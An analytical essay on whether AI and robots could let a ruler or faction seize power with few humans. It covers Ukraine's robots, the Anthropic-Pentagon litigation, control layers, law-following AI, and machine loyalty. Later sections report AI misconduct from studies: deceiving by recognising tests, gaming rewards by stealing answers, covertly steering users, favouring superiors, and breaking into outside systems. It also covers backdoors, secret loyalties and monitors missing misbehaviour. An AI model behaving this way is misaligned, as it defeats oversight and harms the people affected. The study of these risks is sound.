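Some evidence suggests that machines can reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front in some sectors in Ukraine, far fewer than NATO planners thought possible during the Cold War. Machines made this possible, but Ukraine had to spread its forces thinly because it was short of soldiers, which gives it a strong reason to automate. Its defence minister said in January that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and some 2 million men were evading mobilisation.

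Ukraine's forces planned to replace up to 30 per cent of their personnel in the hardest sectors with robots by the end of 2026, according to The Insider. Even if the plan fully succeeded, people would still fill at least 70 per cent of the posts in those sectors, where automation was most urgent.

These robots still fall short of the ones that Davidson and colleagues assume. Russian jamming cuts radio and satellite links, and fibre-optic cables cannot be jammed but do break or run out. Robots on wheels or tracks cannot cross much of the ground that infantry can climb or wade through. RAND expects that, for the foreseeable future, robots will mostly support infantry instead of replacing them. Better autonomy would make broken links less of a problem, and developers are working on navigation without GPS and on robots that can carry on or return after losing contact. A state using robots against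 its own population would face less jamming than an army at the front, because few protesters own electronic-warfare equipment. It would also control the mobile networks.

### Arresting, searching and guarding

A ruler who wants to stay in power needs police work more often than battles, and the evidence from Ukraine applies only partly to police work. A combat robot can succeed by blowing itself up, but to make an arrest, a machine would have to find the right person, get through a door and perhaps up a flight of stairs, and hold a struggling person without killing them. Then someone has to search the flat, move the prisoner, and feed and guard them for months.

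In 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used a flying drone and a ground robot carrying anti-tank mines to strike a Russian dugout that infantry had failed to storm. Two survivors held out a piece of cardboard asking to surrender, and a drone led them down the road to Ukrainian infantry, who took them prisoner. Such surrenders are no longer rare. Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russian soldiers had surrendered to unmanned systems in a single winter, the Lowy Institute reports. A regime willing to kill anyone who disobeyed a drone could therefore probably make many people walk to a prison without a human escort, but it would still need people, or much better machines, to run the prison.

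General-purpose robots are a long way from doing the rest. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites a finding by Stanford researchers that AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks. Demonstrations can make robots seem more capable. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. But Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that it followed a track mapped in advance, in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it. A robot searching a stranger's flat would have none of these advantages.

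Police forces already use robots, but in narrow roles. In 2016 Dallas police steered a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to a gunman and detonated them, killing him. New York's police tried out a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. It had cameras and a button for calling a person, but no mechanical arms. Better machines will follow, but these older ones left arrests entirely to human officers.

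Guarding a building is probably the easiest of these tasks to automate. The robot that held a position for 45 days did something similar, but most people who approach a ministry are not enemy soldiers. In 1989, a machine gun on tracks could have kept the crowds out of the Stasi's offices only by firing or by making people believe it would.

AI can already read, sort and summarise documents quickly, so a secret police force like the Stasi could now cut many of the paperwork jobs involved in surveillance, well before a robot could arrest anyone. It would still need officers to make arrests, and they are the people whose refusal matters most during a crackdown.

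### Staff officers and targeting

AI has advanced furthest in the work that officers do at desks. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in the United States, in which an AI system and human planners each drew up plans for a complex operation. Evaluators judged whether each plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available aircraft. The AI took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 per cent for the humans.

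The test made the software look somewhat better than it was. The company that supplied the best system had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem, and the exercise lasted only two weeks. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has also had a system called Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and offers commanders options within seconds, though people still choose the targets.

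Richards and Arrington think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but mostly preserve the part that coordinates the work and takes responsibility for it. Their reason is that a large staff can keep working if it loses a section chief or a network link during a crisis, while a very small one may not. A ruler with ten people and an AI staff would have the same weakness.

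Ordinary office work has changed much less. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that the Pentagon's typical staff officers make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, essentially as their predecessors did in 1996 or 1956. He believes agencies could automate much of this, but warns that too much automation would weaken officers' judgement and break the chain of accountability for decisions. The US Army is also developing AI agents to attack enemy computer systems, a job soldiers have mostly done until now. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) describes the programme as still at an early stage.

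People can remain in an automated process without having much chance to refuse. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets, and human analysts reportedly spent only about 20 seconds on each recommendation, according to Vision of Humanity. At that speed, one analyst could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Other people still had to carry out the strikes, but very few had to review the evidence and agree compared with the number of targets, and they had little time to form an objection. A ruler who wants to depend on fewer people may find it more realistic to keep officials, but give them so little information and time that their consent is a formality, than to automate their work completely.

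A plotter who uses AI for planning needs fewer people who might give him away. He can work out which bridges to close without asking a staff section, but he still needs people to close them.

### Steckler's objection

Steckler, who has commanded an American military company, argues that seizing power by force is much harder than many writers on AI suggest. He is writing about AI systems that act on their own, without a human plotter, and is responding to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that states will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Governments and armies might then come to depend on AI completely, which would give rogue AI a way to take power.

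Steckler thinks AI could do this by taking over the army's existing weapons, building its own, or inducing soldiers not to fight. He thinks the American armed forces would be hard to take over in the way people usually imagine. They have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and their equipment is generally guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

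He also expects the army to change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might overcome any one of the obstacles, but thinks it unlikely that all the necessary events would happen.

A human plotter would avoid some of these difficulties. A president can order the officer with the key to open an armoury instead of having to hack the lock. He can also order the rest of the army to stay in barracks, and many units would at first assume the order was lawful. But an officer like Steckler can refuse to open the armoury. As long as people hold the keys, the locks that protect the army against rogue AI also keep a president dependent on those people.

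Davidson and colleagues can reply that a coup needs only part of a state's forces. If a few battalions are enough, it would involve perhaps 3,000 posts rather than 2 million. If humans still did 5 per cent of the work and one supervisor oversaw every 100 automated posts, a force of that size would need about 179 people. With 1 per cent and one supervisor for every 1,000, it would need about 33. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the plan would stay secret about 17 per cent of the time with 179 people and about 72 per cent with 33.

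This answers Steckler's point about the size of the army, but not his point about the machines. Today's drones need people to launch and fly them, and a battalion of them would take nearly as many people as a battalion of soldiers. His examples of slow change are weaker evidence, because they come mostly from peacetime or the start of a war. In Ukraine, the number of military units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Somebody still has to steer those robots, but the units adopted them within months because soldiers were dying on the supply routes.

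## Whose orders automated enforcers would follow

Steckler's helicopters stay on the ground until the officer responsible for them agrees to release them. If machines take over that officer's job, control passes to whoever determines what the machines do, and that may not be the ruler. The coup argument depends on machines obeying one person or a small group, but an AI system takes direction from the company that trained it, the agency that runs it and whoever is giving it orders at the time. Who has the final say hardly matters while they all agree, but during a coup they probably would not.

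### Six layers of control

People can control an automated force through its training, written behaviour rules, the operator's instructions, command credentials, software updates, and physical access to the machines. Some of the best public evidence about these forms of control comes from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's AI model, Claude.

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, until it behaves as the developer wants. The limits it learns then apply wherever people use it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US federal health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency could not simply order the model to comply. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District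 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, but these affect a model only as far as the developer trains it to follow them. Developers also write usage policies that forbid customers to use a model for certain purposes, but these policies need not have any effect on the model.

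The operating agency adds its own instructions, for example that a model should only analyse satellite images. It also issues command credentials, the passwords or cryptographic keys used to check that an order is genuine, though the wrong person may hold them. Software updates usually need both the developer, which makes them, and the agency, which decides whether to install them. Anyone who can reach the machines, or the computers that run their AI, can switch the machines off.

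| Layer | Who usually holds it | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The developer, over the agency's instructions, if the trained limits hold |
| Written behaviour rules | The developer, though a large customer can bargain over them | Whoever controls training; for a usage policy, the agency, until a court steps in |
| Operator's instructions | The agency | The agency, over individual users but not over trained limits |
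| Command credentials | The agency, and the ruler if he controls its head | Whoever has the keys |
| Software updates | The developer makes them, the agency installs them | Whoever can act without the other's consent |
| Physical access or off-switch | Soldiers, technicians and data-centre staff | Whoever gets there first, for the machines within reach |

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic has no access to the model after delivery, so it cannot see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. Monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The Pentagon therefore controls almost everything about Claude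 Gov after Anthropic has trained and delivered it.

Who wins a conflict over control of automated enforcers depends largely on how long it lasts. Within a few hours, credentials and physical access matter most, because nobody could train, test and install a new model that quickly. Over several months, the party that trains the next model has the advantage. An agency with a copy of the weights and good enough engineers could retrain the model itself and remove the developer's limits.

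### A president, a court and a parliament

Suppose an army has 500 armed robots in the capital. At 10 p.m. the president orders them to surround parliament and keep its members out, to stop them from voting the next morning on his removal. At midnight the supreme court forbids the operation.

If the robots obey the commander-in-chief, a court ruling does not stop them from blocking the legislature's doors. Only people with access to the robots, or to the network that carries their orders, could stop them. The designers must also have decided whether the robots obey the president personally or whoever holds the office. Suppose the legislators meet in a hotel instead and vote to remove him. Robots built to obey the officeholder should now obey his successor, but somebody has to transfer the credentials. If the official who does that supports the old president, the robots will go on obeying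 him. Robots built to obey him personally would not switch even if the successor had the right credentials.

Robots that obey the law would have to establish quickly that a court ruling against the president is genuine, that the court had the authority to make it, and that no emergency law overrides it. The president's lawyers would have arguments on all three. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

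The designers could instead make the robots stand still whenever the president and a court disagree. In this case, that would protect the vote. But the president could describe the same deployment as protection against a mob, and if a real mob arrived, the idle robots would leave the members undefended. Anyone who could forge a court ruling could also immobilize the government's robots.

If the developer can change the robots remotely, the outcome depends on the people who run the company. They could follow the ruling and disable the robots, give in to a president who can ruin their business, or use the robots to close parliament for themselves. A developer able to stop anybody's coup could therefore carry out its own. If the agency must install every update, as with Claude Gov, the developer can do nothing before ten in the morning. It could only have helped earlier, by training the robots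 to refuse such orders.

Human battalion commanders would answer the same legal questions differently, and the president could not be sure beforehand which of them would march and which would stall. Robots running the same model would probably all make the same choice, so one design decision would replace hundreds of separate human decisions.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought in court over the company's restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all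 but these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's new title), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

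Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Pentagon guidance had connected with sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

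Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon followed with formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating after announcing the ban. On 4 March a senior official had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

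In the other case, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that this was not punishment for speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

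The timing is as relevant to coups as the rulings are. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the president's post, and an internal State Department message gave the reason as "per POTUS". Judge Lin first blocked the ban 27 days later, and her final ruling took six months. Officials who could have refused obeyed an order that a judge later found unlawful, because people in government normally presume that orders from the top are legal. Law-abiding machines that made the same presumption would also have obeyed, long before a judge could stop them.

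### Why the government sees a developer's influence as a risk

The Pentagon mainly argued that a company able to build limits into a model can also affect what the model does in a war. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He added that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

In California, the government dropped much of this argument. Anthropic showed that it had no access to its models after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government then relied on the concern that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

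The court in Washington took this fear more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said it hardly mattered whether the current model or the next one posed the risk, because everyone knew the Pentagon would need a new one within three months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

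The majority also decided that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without any hostile motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce terms the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) summarises both opinions. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

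The evidence against Anthropic itself was weak. The health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic had not adapted for government work. Judge Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop the overseas operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation.

The general argument is much stronger, and Davidson and colleagues' warning about secret loyalties relies on the same premise. A supplier that openly negotiates limits has no more power over training than one that promises to obey. So if Claude is no riskier than other opaque models, the same worry applies to every developer, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

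There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon's position, since Americans can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is persuasive as long as the uses are lawful. A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't permit a coup, but if the machine has no limits of its own, the agency giving the orders decides in practice what is lawful.

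If the appeals ruling stands, a government can exclude a developer that insists on limits and buy from one that does not. Hegseth had already told Anthropic he had such suppliers. In March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a discussion of recent American military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. One developer's refusal therefore protects against a coup only if its competitors also refuse or cannot match its technology.

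### What laboratories' published rules cover

*'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) describes the 84-page "constitution" that Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. The constitution absolutely prohibits Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if Anthropic itself asks. Anthropic's reasoning is close to La Boétie's, in that Claude should be ready to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

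OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more general. In the late 2025 version, the company listed mass surveillance among the severe harms its models should never facilitate. It also ruled out using the models to erode participation in civic processes, which would presumably cover closing a parliament.

These documents give much less assurance about military versions. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-public models and acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov goes through some alignment training, but the two limits in dispute with the Pentagon were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for their own arrangement. Amodei, a competitor of OpenAI, called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

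Davidson and colleagues recommend putting rules against coups into both the published documents and the terms of government contracts. They also want developers to enforce some of those terms technically, so that no leader can remove them alone. A limit trained into the model would do this better than a contract clause, but it is also the kind of built-in restriction that the appeals court counted against Anthropic.

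### Law-following AI

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI, a standard that would not depend on a company's own values. AI systems would be designed to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. According to the summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they would refuse even when breaking the law would serve the person they work for.

The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law assumes that a human agent has his own duty to obey the law. A driver who runs somebody over on his employer's orders is guilty too, so the employer cannot count on finding a willing driver. An AI system does not fear prison, and it has no such duty unless somebody designs it in. Without that duty, an employer or a president could use as many AI systems to break the law as his computers could run.

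Requiring machines to refuse illegal orders answers part of the Pentagon's complaint, because legislatures and courts would set the limits and no company would have to decide which military operations it approved of. It would also go further than an "any lawful use" clause, which does not require the machine itself to refuse.

One objection is that the law is often unclear, especially in a crisis, when a robot outside a parliament would have only minutes to interpret it. Even in the calmer setting of the Anthropic case, three experienced judges considered the same statute and facts for months and split two to one over whether "manipulate" implies a bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a different purpose.

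Another difficulty is that legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as criminal intent are hard to apply to machines, and that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Amodei raised this kind of worry about surveillance. An official may legally look up one person's public records, and a law-following system might treat doing the same for the whole population as legal.

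Defenders of law-following machines can reply that the orders that matter most in a coup are seldom the hardest to judge legally. Keeping elected members out of parliament in defiance of the supreme court, for example, is illegal on almost any reading of the law. Designers could make machines refuse clearly illegal orders and, in doubtful cases, avoid any use of force that a court could not later undo. A plotter could still divide the operation into innocent-looking pieces, such as ordering one group of robots to guard a door and another to close a road for repairs. Only the system that planned the whole operation would have enough information to recognise the coup, so that system would have to follow the law too.

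A deeper objection is that a ruler can change the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". But he was describing rules in general, and the rules built into an army's machines could be a dictator's decrees. A president whose party controls the legislature and who has appointed most of the judges could legalise each step before taking it. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president installs loyal AI throughout the government. The AI has only minimal legal checks, and judges under pressure allow this.

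If automated enforcers followed the law, a president who wanted to change it would have to persuade several hundred legislators and a majority of the supreme court. He would still need a winning coalition, and he would have to assemble it in public. Law-following machines would therefore be a real obstacle to a sudden coup by a president without that support, or by a general or company executive, who could not pass laws at all.

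Machines designed to follow the law would be much less of an obstacle to a ruler who had already taken over the legislature and the courts. Designers could try to prevent this by tying the machines to the constitution as it stood on a particular date, but then the machines would not follow amendments passed by a later, freely elected parliament either. Somebody would need the authority to tell the machines which changes were valid, and a ruler who controlled that person could make his decrees count as law.

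## Whether a ruler could trust machines to stay loyal

Suppose a ruler has won that authority. The courts accept his decrees, he holds the command credentials, and the machines are supposed to obey him alone. He still cannot be sure they will obey when he needs them. Rulers with human guards have the same worry, and over centuries they have found remedies such as promoting relatives, setting one unit to watch another, and making sure their officers would fall with them. Because machines have no relatives and nothing to lose, hardly any of these remedies work on them.

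### Four ways the machines could fail him

The most common failure would probably be ordinary error. Robots guarding a palace might freeze after a faulty update, or mistake a loyal battalion for mutineers and fire on it. Such errors are accidental and don't give anyone else control of the machines. A ruler's engineers can find many of them by testing, since a faulty sensor also malfunctions during tests.

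A secret loyalty would probably pass such tests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries. It also describes a real case in which a leading AI model in public use consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than an army with a hidden commander, but the model's users had no obvious way of knowing whose opinions they were getting.

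An intruder could also take control of machines that were loyal when they left the factory. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks foreign states highest for skill among likely attackers and gives them almost unlimited budgets. They can break into networks, recruit insiders or tamper with suppliers. Testing before delivery might reveal security weaknesses, but it cannot detect an attack that happens later.

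The remaining danger is an AI that pursues aims of its own. Developers reward an AI in training for what it does, so it can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Machines rewarded for obeying a ruler might likewise learn to obey whoever controls the rewards, or to look obedient while somebody is checking.

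| Failure | When it would show | Who commands the machines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | At any time, including in tests | The ruler, if he can repair them soon enough |
| Secret loyalty | When the hidden master needs them | The hidden master |
| Capture by an intruder | When the intruder acts | The intruder, until somebody locks him out |
| Aims of the AI's own | When nobody can stop it any longer | No human being |

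All four might first appear to the ruler as a unit doing something that nobody ordered. Researchers at Anthropic have the same difficulty when a model misbehaves in a simulation and they want to know whether it made an ordinary mistake. The ruler's remedy depends on the cause. He should repair an error, change the keys after a break-in, and perhaps shut everything down if the AI itself is the problem. If he mistakes a software fault for treason, he may execute an engineer he needs to fix it.

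### Testing a guard and testing a copy

A ruler cannot see what a guard is thinking, so he judges the man by his record, his family and what he stands to lose. A guard with doubts has good reason to hide them until it is safe to desert. The ruler can test a guard with a fake plot, but only once or twice, because the guard will remember the trick and may tell his friends.

Engineers can test an AI's loyalty in ways that nobody can test a general's. They can put the AI through thousands of simulated coups, wipe its memory after each one, and change a single detail to see whether its response changes. If the AI would betray the ruler in one such situation out of a thousand, 3,000 tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Engineers can also search its training data and examine its internal activity.

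Tests of an AI's loyalty are reliable only if they include the kind of situation in which it would turn against the ruler, and if it behaves in them as it would in a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute put three Anthropic models through realistic simulations of research work and found no sabotage. But the models could partly recognise which scenarios were safety tests, and an AI that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. A coup would also be hard to simulate convincingly, because the simulation would need crowds, news reports and contradictory orders.

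Copying also concentrates the risk of disloyalty. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 guards and each has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. About 100 will be traitors, but the other 9,900 can stop them. If he replaces the guards with 10,000 copies of one AI that has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the average number of traitors is still 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance that he has none and a 1 per cent chance that he has 10,000.

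A ruler might well accept a 1 per cent risk that a model is disloyal if he took it only once. If he installed a new model twice a year, though, and each had the same independent risk, the chance of at least one disloyal model would reach 18 per cent within ten years. He could keep one well-tested model permanently, but his machines would then fall behind those of other countries, and any flaw that the tests had missed would remain. Using models from several makers would limit the damage that one flaw could do, but it would make command more divided.

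### Who checks the machines

A dictator who knows nothing about AI cannot judge tests of his robots' loyalty himself, so he has to trust whoever reports the results. Human experts know far more about the machines than he does and may mislead him. He could instead use other AI systems as auditors, but they may come from the same company as the machines or have learned from the same data. An auditor that shares a flaw with the machines could pass every one of them.

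AI companies already rely heavily on AI monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged records and roughly one in a million of all the records. Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI with the wrong aims helps to train and test its successor. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, an attacker who could reach the training process could also tamper with the monitor.

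During tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic found that its audits before release had given no warning of this. It also found that one new type of AI monitor would have missed the worst case, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors that Anthropic tried on the same records caught the behaviour, so a ruler would do better with several kinds of check than with one.

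A ruler who kept the final decision for himself would be less protected than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents secretly tried to promote one option to their users, and the users chose it 86 per cent of the time. Some of them would no doubt have chosen it anyway, but a ruler who picks from a list drawn up by an AI is in much the same position as they were.

Even an AI with no secret loyalty may favour whoever it reports to, as *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found in 5,757 trials with eight models. Each model had to recommend whether an invented company should cut an investment that would pay off later. Cutting it would raise current profits, and in half the trials the chief executive was about to miss a profit target that his $250,000 bonus depended on. Whoever the model reported to, it received the same facts and an instruction to be objective. The only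 changes were the recipient of the advice and two sentences stating whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or outside auditors.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive moved 8.1 points towards cutting on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.3 for models that reported to the auditors. The difference is modest and statistically borderline, and only five of the eight models leaned clearly towards the chief executive's interest. A follow-up gave stronger evidence of loyalty. Models that reported to the chief executive moved 12.2 points when the bonus was his and 4.2 when it was a colleague's.

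A ruler might welcome an AI that protects its superior's interests without being asked. But most machines in a government would report to a minister or a general, and might favour that official over the ruler. The machines that did report to the ruler might slant their advice to please him, like the yes-men he had hoped to replace.

### Experiments with hidden aims

Several research groups have deliberately given a model a hidden aim, then measured how well auditors who did not know the aim could find it. In an early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a hidden behaviour could survive safety training, and that training against the behaviour could even teach the model to hide it. Other researchers then found that a simple check of the models' internal activity exposed these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger (2026) point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges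 Black-Box Audits* that it is still unknown whether this would work on models trained to defeat such checks.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and had four teams with different degrees of access try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Examining the model's internal workings could reveal the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. These results are encouraging for a ruler, although the hidden objective had nothing to do with serving a rival.

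People cannot play such a game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and used an AI investigator that could examine each model repeatedly. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator had ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It named the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only converse with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average was 22 per cent, and no tool helped by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was a small AI model, so a stronger one would probably do better.

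Lamerton and Roger studied a case close to the ruler's problem. They prepared models in three sizes that served a particular politician by encouraging his most extreme supporters to commit acts such as violence or sabotage. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent when the politician was somebody else. Auditors who could only talk to the models, and did not know whom they served, detected nothing. When the auditors knew the politician's name, their best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

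Searching the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of the data for signs of trouble, and even where incriminating conversations were rarest, one of the three it rated most suspicious was in fact incriminating. That would be enough to start an investigation, and it would make the company's records more useful to a worried ruler than any interview with its AI.

A dictator already has a list of rivals, so he could test his machines for loyalty to each of them. With 50 suspects, 200 situations that might reveal the loyalty and 20 trials for each combination, he would need 200,000 trials. A ruler with a large data centre could perhaps run that many, but he would still have to think of the right situation. He would also get false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew everything about a model's loyalty to a politician, the smallest unmodified model gave answers that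 looked loyal to the politician in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent for the version that had the loyalty.

The best results came from people and AI working together on models that did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. An experienced human auditor then sorted all five models correctly within two hours and was more than 97 per cent sure of each saboteur. The AI auditor by itself exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it by averaging its results over thousands of conversations. The ruler would therefore still need an experienced human auditor.

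A model can also develop a hidden bad disposition that nobody planted. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied a large model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. In simulations, it attacked outside computers to steal the answers to a test. It seemed well behaved in evaluations that offered no obvious score to win, and the researchers concluded that ordinary tests could barely detect the problem.

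A secret that affects what an AI does may be hard to keep out of what it writes, which would help auditors looking for hidden loyalties. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write something else. A model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and its secret was guessed at once. When told to actively hide the word, models tended to steer away from it, which also left a detectable trace. However, a word in a model's instructions is much simpler than a loyalty acquired in training.

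### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that dictators have more to fear from AI than democracies do. In his book *Nexus* he calls them "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus*). He explained in an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, who overthrow them or turn them into puppets. He argued that AI systems running surveillance and sorting information would be a new kind of subordinate that a dictator could not frighten or punish.

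Harari argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". In another talk, he said the only thing missing was for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

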